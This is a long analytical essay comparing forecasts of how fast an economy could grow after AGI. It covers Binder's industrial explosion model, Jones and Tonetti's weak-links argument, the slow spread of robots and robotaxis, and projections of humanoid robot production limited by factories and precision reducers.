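Delays also reduce the long-run growth rate, and they do more damage to an economy that would otherwise grow faster. If capital would grow at a rate *r* without any delay, and new capital takes *τ* years to start working, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

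*g* = *r* × *e*^(−*gτ*)

A half-year delay cuts a growth rate of 0.8 by a quarter, to about 0.6, and a rate of 1.6 by almost 40%, to just under 1.

This limits how much an automated economy could gain from better production methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because companies employ people. Binder also lets companies build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since there is little use for equipment that lasts thirty years in an economy that doubles every year.

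Some of the gains come from going back to older methods. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for each unit of output. With free labour, its von Neumann growth rate would have been more than twice today's. A steel mill that needs fifty workers but little equipment, a poor choice at high wages, would make sense if robots were cheap. Binder estimates that such changes could together shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. This range is less certain than the original one-year estimate, because several of the changes depend on how far engineers could simplify equipment or how easily labour could replace it.

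Binder finds that demolishing existing buildings and machines and reusing their components would make utilities double only a few months sooner, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. Davidson and Hadshar do expect taking over existing factories to help in the early years, and Kokotajlo's forecast relies on converting car plants. But most of the roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment in the United States is in areas such as housing, shops and healthcare. People still need much of this, and buildings such as apartment blocks are of little use for making machine tools.

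These findings are compatible with Kokotajlo's plan if we consider only robots. Robots need only a small share of total capital, so a few converted car plants could greatly increase the number of robots, though they would increase the power supply much less.

### Oil, metals and sunlight

Fast growth would force companies to use poorer ores and deeper wells. Binder estimates that mines would need two to three times as much capital per ton of copper, nickel, lead or zinc over the first several doublings, and about one and a half times as much for iron. This would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, because mining makes up about 1% of output.

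Oil is a bigger problem. About half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas producers needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.58. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Binder's answer is to switch to electricity. At the costs analysts project for 2030, an all-nuclear grid would allow growth of 0.50 a year, and a grid of solar panels with four hours of batteries would allow 0.45. The economy would then double in about a year and a half. But four hours of storage would not last through the night, so a reliable solar grid would cost more and grow more slowly. Binder's four-year estimate for the first doubling is based on today's methods of generating power, so it does not include the switch. A country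 that refused to burn more fossil fuel would probably need longer.

Energy supply might eventually become much easier to expand. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that present-day solar plants take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, including everything their suppliers use, which is far longer than any other industry in the calculation. Most of a solar panel's material helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a thinner panel that would last one year and could generate the energy used to make it in days. A power system built this way might double in weeks.

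The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Reaching about 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power supply, would also use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium. Manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher price, and might be able to design cells without caesium.

Davidson and Hadshar also guess that resource shortages would not stop growth. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or improved their mines. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* replied that most of human history was spent at the Malthusian limit, where population grew until food ran short. The commenter is right about the time before industrialization. Industrial economies have been good at finding substitutes, but they usually had decades to do it, and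 an economy that doubled every year would have to find them much faster.

### Whether anyone would follow the plan

Binder's planner always makes the best investment and never has to persuade anyone to sell land or approve a power line. The results therefore show how fast an economy could grow, but a forecast would also have to account for what investors, voters and governments would choose. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), accepted that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thought the analyses "say very little about its likelihood".

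In an interview published by Forethought, Binder mainly replies that competition would make restraint difficult. Suppose two countries of equal size could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would quickly notice the gap. Binder also expects bans to fail, since companies could move to places that allowed robots and the profits would keep growing.

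This is a good reason to expect somebody to build an automated economy, but a weaker reason to expect them to do it at the planner's pace. Competing companies would duplicate each other's work, misjudge demand and wait for permits. Binder acknowledges that investors might take time to redirect their money and that early construction could be slow. But the model starts from the 2017 economy. By the time AGI arrives, companies may already have built many more robots, chip factories and power plants, which would shorten the build-up.

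A more basic objection is that the model assumes full automation. Binder agrees that everything depends on this assumption, and concludes that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. Binder writes that this prediction may be correct, but that it is "a claim about technology rather than economics". In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds that discussions of AGI focus on cognitive ability, but this is no reason to think AGI could not act in the physical world. Whether parents would accept a robot babysitter does not matter for the growth rate, because only industries such as construction, mining and manufacturing have to be automated.

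Binder also argues that a few stubborn tasks in those industries would not hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. In the sector model, that much growth would take roughly six to nine years, which would give engineers time to automate the remaining task. The argument is strongest if such tasks are easy to learn. If they needed experienced toolmakers or high-voltage electricians, training enough people could take several years.

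## The case for a transition over decades

The main argument for a multi-decade transition is that a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back growth for much longer than Binder expects. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, have built this idea into a model of the American economy. Timothy Lee is cautious because robots that already work, such as driverless taxis, have spread slowly.

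In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over mental and physical tasks gradually, not from a date on which AGI arrives. AGI in the wider sense therefore comes only when machines can do the last task.

### How weak links limit output

A faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however good its other parts were. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the whole economy has a milder version of this problem. A machine can fully replace a worker within a task, but doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another.

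The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is below one, every task is essential. In simplified form, output is

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done. When σ is one half, this becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). With two tasks and ten units of each, output is 5. If a machine made the first task unlimited, 1/*Y*₁ would fall to zero and output would rise to 10. It would then stay at 10 until someone found a way to do more of the second task.

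Computers are the main real-world example. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. As computing power got cheaper, the share of US business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, that share would have kept growing. Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity of substitution below one would produce the pattern we see.

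### What unlimited mental work would add

The model gives a simple formula for the gain when a group of tasks becomes free and unlimited. Suppose these tasks now account for a share *s* of all costs. In a competitive economy, that is also their share of the sum inside the brackets above. Once they are unlimited, their part of the sum falls to zero, which leaves 1 − *s* of the original total. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so it grows by a factor of

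(1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ−1))

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half, an unlimited supply of an input that makes up a share *s* of the economy multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%.

The same formula shows how much AGI could raise output without robots. Suppose mental work makes up 40% of costs and AI makes all of it free. With σ at one half, output rises by a factor of 1/0.6, an increase of two-thirds. It then stops rising until machines take over physical work too.

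The US economy, growing at 2% a year, would normally take about 26 years to grow by two-thirds. If it grew that much within five years, growth would average 11% a year. The formula limits the size of the gain but doesn't imply the gain would come slowly.

The size depends heavily on σ. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Work that becomes free, as a share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
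|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Mental work, one third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mental work, 40% | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| Almost everything, 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity between tasks, at 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper. They cite studies that put the elasticity between labour and capital at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model σ has to be lower than that. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar example from Jones's published essay, in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

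On these figures, the gain of two-thirds is near the optimistic end. But the studies cover an economy in which no major input was ever free. If mental work cost nothing, engineers could redesign products and buildings to need less physical labour, and the elasticity might be higher than in the past.

### What seventy years of automation suggest

To estimate how quickly machines have taken over work, Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private US businesses in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

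Jones and Tonetti then looked at the sources of productivity growth and found that machines had improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had. They point out that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than one in 1950. Replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same brings no immediate gain, but productivity then rises as machines improve. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at their old ones, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

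These results rely heavily on a chatbot's judgement. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate at which machines took over tasks, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The simulation of future growth adds a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and part of the extra output pays for research. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

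In the other simulation, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Actual incomes can't become infinite, so this result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

The rate at which machines take over the remaining work explains much of the difference. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remainder each year, it would take nearly 80 years to get down to 5%. At 4% a year, the computer industry's rate, it would take about 33 years. The feedback loop speeds this up, and Jones and Tonetti estimate its strength as

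Φ ≈ (*p* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

Here *p* is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), *x* is the share of their remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the growth rate of total output (3%). If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. Φ is about 1 for private business and 2 for the computer industry. A lower σ reduces Φ because weak links limit output more, so each round of automation adds less.

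These estimates are still changing. In a February talk on the January version of *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti expected a delay of about 75 years before any explosion, according to Balsinde (2026). Jones's slides from May show growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the faster simulation, up from just under 10% in the March paper. The length of the transition depends on which past pattern holds. If AI resembles most past automation, the wait for an explosion could last past the end of the century. If all machines start to improve as computers did, the wait could be over in about 35 years, and very fast growth would begin well before that.

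### Robots that worked but spread slowly

Lee bases his 10-to-20-year estimate for scaling up robot production partly on machines he has reported on. Six years before his Asterisk interview, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunch with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, and that delivering lunch was not very profitable.

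Lee makes a similar argument about robotaxis. About ten years ago, software from Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99% of driving situations correctly. Observers tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%, but it proved very hard to say how long it would take to make a hundred times fewer mistakes. Waymo now has a working system, but Lee expects it to need years more to build enough cars and get permission to run them. Jones also uses self-driving cars as an example of slow change, because more than 20 years have passed since driverless cars completed a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA.

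By August 2026, Waymo's cars were operating in more than ten US cities and had driven hundreds of millions of kilometres, as Binder reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*. Binder attributes the slow expansion to mapping each new city and writing special software for it, which an AI with human-level intelligence would not need. This answers the software part of Lee's argument well, but it doesn't address the work of building and repairing vehicles or persuading regulators to allow them.

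Lee worries most about repairs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, however clever its software. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, asked him in a debate whether we should simply extrapolate once the number of good robots was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once manufacturing gets going, but said progress in reliability is much harder to forecast.

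Lee's estimate implies growth close to the rates that Davidson and Hadshar expect. The fleet would have to double every 8 to 19 months to grow from about 16,000 robots, the number of humanoids made in 2025, to between 100 million and a billion in 10 to 20 years. Lee arrives at a longer transition mainly because he starts counting when a robot has all the physical abilities of a person, and he thinks engineers are a long way from building one.

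### Whether the model only postpones AGI

Cunningham's main reply to Jones and Tonetti is that their model produces modest growth because it assumes AGI will not arrive for decades. Cunningham asks why anyone is confident that it will take so long.

Others object to the use of past data. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since an economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. In the model, new ideas make machines generally better at all tasks, but Coey expects companies to direct their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards would be greatest. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a separate input that investment can increase.

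For robots, the stronger point is that research can be directed. Mental work would already be abundant after AGI in the narrower sense, and digital workers would make it more so. Physical work would be scarce and expensive, so companies would have strong reason to direct their new AI researchers to robots. The number of remaining tasks could then fall much faster than 1.7% a year.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its author expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. After that, the elasticity would hardly matter because human labour would no longer be the weak link, though energy might be scarce instead. The author predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to different views of when such robots will arrive.

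Jones and Tonetti's own equations support this interpretation, since growth in their model also explodes if machines can eventually do every task. They disagree with Cunningham more about when AGI in the wider sense will come than about what would follow. Their argument is more relevant to AGI in the narrower sense, because an AI that could do only remote work would leave many essential tasks to people.

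A survey suggests that some experts would still expect moderate growth even if AI improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public took the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. In the full paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that the median forecast in every group was for US growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts.

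The researchers also asked about the "rapid" scenario that Cunningham discusses. They counted AI as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%. They gave slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies as reasons for their caution about growth in general. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

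Weak links could explain part of this. In the scenario, machines surpass people at "most" tasks, which leaves room for bottlenecks. Over 25 years, the 1.5 points of extra annual growth that the experts expected from rapid progress would make the economy about 45% larger. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives the same gain if machines make 58% of today's work free. The economists' forecast is therefore consistent with weak links only if machines take over little more than half of all work and the people they replace add nothing elsewhere. Those assumptions are cautious for a scenario in which robots can help in any home or factory.

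The economist Tyler Cowen is also sceptical of a fast take-off. According to Cunningham, one of Cowen's reasons is that IQ is only loosely related to pay, so more intelligence may be worth less than AI researchers assume. Cunningham answers that the calculation in *Taking AGI Literally* adds workers of ordinary ability rather than cleverer ones. This is convincing if each AI can do a whole job. But if people are paid partly for skills that software lacks, such as working with their hands, an AI that copied only their intelligence would be worth less than a human worker.

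### One task in twenty

Binder responds to the weak-links argument that production could still grow twentyfold if people had to do one task in twenty. This depends on workers moving to the tasks that remain.

The formula for free tasks leaves this out because it keeps everyone at the same task, as if people who lost their desk jobs did no other work. Jones and Tonetti's model does let workers move to other tasks, and its equations can be used to check Binder's figure. Suppose that people do all the work at first, spread evenly across tasks, and that machines then make 95% of the tasks unlimited. Each remaining task gets 20 times as many workers. With σ at 0.3, the abundance of the other tasks raises output 3.6-fold and the extra workers raise it another 20-fold, for a total of 72 times the original output. If σ were zero, so that every product needed all the tasks in fixed proportions, the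 first gain would disappear and output would rise 20-fold.

Binder's reply therefore holds even if the weak-link effect is as strong as possible. The harder question is whether enough workers could move, and this is also true for AGI without robots. If wages make up two-thirds of costs and mental work 40%, physical labour accounts for about 27%. If all desk workers moved to physical work and were as valuable there as in their old jobs, the supply of physical labour would be two and a half times as large. With σ at one half, output would rise to about 2.3 times its original level, compared with 1.67 times if they stopped working, and equipment would become the next shortage.

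Part of the dispute is also about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may stay with people for decades:

- helping a patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sport

All of these count towards GDP, but only rewiring would matter much to the industrial growth that Binder predicts. GDP might grow quite slowly while steel and machinery production doubled every year.

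#### Moving and retraining

The tasks left over in industry would probably be skilled ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* estimates that about a third of the work in the heavy industries an automated economy needs requires movement and manual dexterity. Maintenance and repair occupations do 18% of that manual work, and Binder considers them particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places. These occupations therefore do about 6% of all the work in these industries, so Binder's example is close to realistic.

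If output doubled every year and each machine still needed as much repair, the number of repairers would also have to double every year. Each repairer would have to train a newcomer every year, and last year's newcomers would already have to be good enough to teach. This might be possible for simple jobs, especially with an AI giving instructions through a phone or headset. It would be much harder for work on high-voltage equipment, where mistakes can be fatal.

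Some evidence suggests that retraining helps. Karger and colleagues cite a study of a US programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened unemployment by about four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. But it helped people find jobs in an economy that was otherwise much the same, so the study is weaker evidence of what would happen if most occupations shrank at once.

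Restrepo's analysis, as Fortune (2026) describes it, includes a transition in which a shortage of computing hardware slows the use of AI, so wages change gradually and workers have time to move. Binder's reply is therefore most convincing if automation is fairly slow at first.

#### Tasks that can't be separated

Some workers would not need to change jobs, because the tasks left for people are part of the jobs they already have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can spend more time on strategy. Jones makes a similar point about radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them, but there are more radiologists today, and they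 earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

Physical work is often harder to rearrange. In the interview with Cotra, Lee says a robot may do 99% of a job but still need someone nearby for the rest, and that such jobs are scattered around the world. Someone needed at a mine in Chile, for example, has to be in Chile.

This could undo much of Binder's twentyfold gain. Suppose twenty mines each need a person to fix problems for one hour in twenty. If the mines were next to each other and the work could wait, one person could look after them all. If they were in different countries and had to shut down until someone fixed the problem, each would need its own worker, who would be idle 95% of the time. Opening twenty times as many mines would then take twenty times as many people, even though machines did nearly all the work.

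Lee thinks that keeping an AI-run industrial civilisation going would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra suggests it might take thousands. Even Lee's number is smaller than the US labour force of about 170 million. If he is right, there would be enough people in total, and shortages would arise because people were in the wrong place or had the wrong skills. Companies could reduce the problem by building new factories close together, keeping spare machines and letting specialists control repair robots remotely. Mines and power lines would be harder, because companies can't choose where the ore is or bring a broken line to a workshop.

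## How many robots could be built, and how soon

A shortage of repair workers would matter only once there were many robots to repair, and humanoids are still rare. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025, and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
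| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this much more speculative than their projections for other robots. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most people who buy humanoids today want them for research or marketing. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because companies buy them for inspection and security. Robot arms have been a mature product for decades, but their growth picked up again in the 2010s as Chinese manufacturing expanded.

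### Humanoid production in 2026

Humanoid robot production kept growing quickly in 2026, though the exact number is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of the year. The research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint counted 19,100 and more than 22,000 robots shipped worldwide, respectively, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier, and gave China 95% of the market.

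Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Galbot, third in Counterpoint's ranking, launched a two-armed robot on wheels in January (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Counterpoint found that entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments, and manufacturing for only 13%.

Companies shipped another 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. Shipments in the third quarter alone were about equal to Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the total for 2026 would be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 estimate, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

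Companies' announced capacity is far larger than these shipments, especially at Tesla, which designed its production line in Fremont, California, to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. In August Tesla was making several hundred a week, up from a few dozen a week in the spring (Lambert 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Even 500 a week would be only 26,000 a year, less than 3% of the line's planned output. Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and data collection, so they may not appear in shipment counts.

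Lambert's figures come from The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which also describes trouble with the robot's intricate hands and with automated equipment on the line. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's own third-quarter report left Optimus capacity blank and gave no production figures. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December that he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

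The American start-up Figure announced that its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and set a goal of 100,000 over four years. Figure has since shown that the line can finish one robot an hour. Running nonstop at that speed, it would make 8,760 a year, which is below the announced capacity.

The Chinese companies have smaller plans but delivered more robots. AgiBot, the largest, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its main rival, Unitree, shipped more than 7,000 in the same period, 杨 reports. UBTech shipped only about a thousand, but raised its 2026 forecast for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

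### What wars reveal about sudden demand

If robots became able to do most manual work, far more people would want them, and production would probably grow faster than it does now. To estimate how much faster, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier demand shocks, in which buyers suddenly wanted much more of some complicated product. The table gives the factor by which production grew each year before and after each shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

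| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

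Denain and Rivière use an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the highest case, rubber, and the lowest, drones. Production of wheeled robots, for example, has been growing by a factor of about 1.22 a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives 1.7, so production would double about every 16 months. They estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones as a group, and five to eight months for quadrupeds, whose production is already growing faster.

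They apply the same method to humanoids in a scenario where the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months and production has reached about 200,000 a year. The 2026 figures fit this assumption well. Third-quarter shipments were running at 64,000 a year, and doubling that every nine months would give about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

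Production that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold a year. A shock would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, and after three years production would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The 30 million figure looks too high, because nothing in the table grew 5.5-fold a year, even in wartime.

The same figures are evidence against Kokotajlo's guess that production could rise tenfold every year without help from AI. Even if humanoid production grew as fast as synthetic rubber production did, the fastest case, going from 16,000 a year to a billion would take about seven years.

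In wartime, governments could order whole industries to change what they made, an advantage robot makers might lack. American car plants switched to military vehicles and increased production for years, then cut it sharply as soon as demand disappeared. But robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to buyers than tanks or shells, so manufacturers would have more money and a stronger reason to solve problems quickly.

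How quickly production can grow also depends on the kind of factory a product needs. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite enormous government spending. Drone makers supplying the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year. Humanoid robots are probably closer to rubber, because large-scale production requires special equipment and a network of suppliers.

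### Building and staffing the factories

Denain and Rivière think a company with unlimited money and demand could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months, compared with the usual ten to twelve. Their main example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Binder gives 168 days for the same plant, probably counting to an earlier milestone. In most Western countries, a new factory takes at least two years.

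Tesla's second Optimus factory, in Texas, suggests that even a company in a hurry builds more slowly in the United States. Construction began at the end of March 2026. Almost six months later, workers had put up most of the main steel frame and were pouring the concrete floors, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026). Tesla wants the plant to eventually make ten million robots a year.

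Western companies can save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, and Denain and Rivière give a general range of six to ten months. Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X at Fremont in early May and had installed most of the robot line there by late October. But learning to use the equipment well may take longer than installing it, since Musk said it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate of a million robots a year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

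Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space humanoids would need on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility, which aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. They assume the plant will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars a year of a typical car plant. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

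But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. If its productivity never improved, making the same ten million robots would take 12 to 40 times as much space. Productivity will surely improve, but the estimate of 20 factories is based on a plant that is still far below its target.

A shortage of workers is unlikely to be the main problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build the 20 factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, and that companies could train most of the staff during construction. Agility's plan to employ 500 people at RoboFab implies a larger workforce. With the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of factory space would need almost 800,000 people. Even this is less than half a percent of the US labour force, and AI would have freed many office workers to take the jobs.

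### Why reducers set the first limit

A factory also needs parts, and most of them are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, and each major joint needs one. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer's gears trade speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

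Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and others that bear weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million humanoids |

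A humanoid needs all three types, so production can't exceed 500,000 a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure, until manufacturers make more planetary and cycloidal reducers. Even that many would be possible only if no one else bought those reducers. Quadrupeds, for instance, use about four planetary reducers each. If their production reached 500,000 a year by the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière project, they would use two million planetary reducers a year, two-thirds of today's output.

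Tesla thinks reducers are even scarcer. 克雷西 (2026) reports in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* that Tesla told shareholders in December that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain wave reducers, six times what the world makes in a year. That implies world output of only 2.3 million a year, a fifth of Denain and Rivière's estimate. The two figures may differ because one includes small or cheap gears that the other leaves out. By Tesla's figure, strain wave reducers would be the tightest limit of all, allowing fewer than 200,000 humanoids a year.

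Better hands could make the shortage worse. The robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation has only basic hands, while the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand. They estimate that if most companies adopted hands like these, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. The effect depends on which gears the fingers use. Tesla uses 14 strain wave reducers per robot, far too few for every finger actuator to have one, and 易 reports that the hands use custom gears. Hands with custom gears would need a new supply of tiny gears, but they might not use up the kinds used in other joints.

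Many early jobs may not require such elaborate hands. Denain and Rivière point out that robots in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

Reducer production can also grow. The gears have to be accurate to within micrometres, which is less demanding than the nanometre precision computer chips require, and reducer plants don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accept low profits, and their suppliers and customers are often in the same industrial area, which helps them improve designs quickly. On present plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to reach at least twice its current level by 2028 and four times by 2030. They think it could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

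Other parts would run short as robot production grew. Current production would supply enough torque sensors and precise position sensors for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough planetary roller screws for about 1.5 million. Denain and Rivière think these figures are probably too low, because companies publish little about their production. But a 30-fold increase in reducer production would help only if the makers of several other parts also expanded about tenfold.

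### Production by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière use these limits to estimate annual robot production at the end of 2030, three years after their imagined demand shock. Companies would spend much of 2028 building humanoid factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production. The table shows the estimates in millions of robots a year.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Very difficult |
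|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | Over 15 |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 | 8–15 | 20 |
| Drones | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 |

Drone production could grow soonest because manufacturers can start without large factories and because propellers are much easier to make than reducers. The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison, and they are more convincing because they account for specific shortages that a historical growth rate leaves out.

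These are rates of production, so the number of humanoids in existence would be smaller. If production grew at a constant rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million over the three years, companies would have built about 7.5 million in total. A slow start in 2028 would lower that total. If production doubled again the next year, the fleet would pass 20 million, about as many robots as Binder's model has in its fourth year. Billions of people do physical work, so even this fleet could replace only a small fraction of them.

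The estimate assumes that people manage production and that robots don't help build other robots. AGI would probably make both assumptions less accurate. AI could find and fix production problems faster than people do, and robots could work night shifts in factories that couldn't find enough staff. But there would probably be too few robots to help much before 2030.

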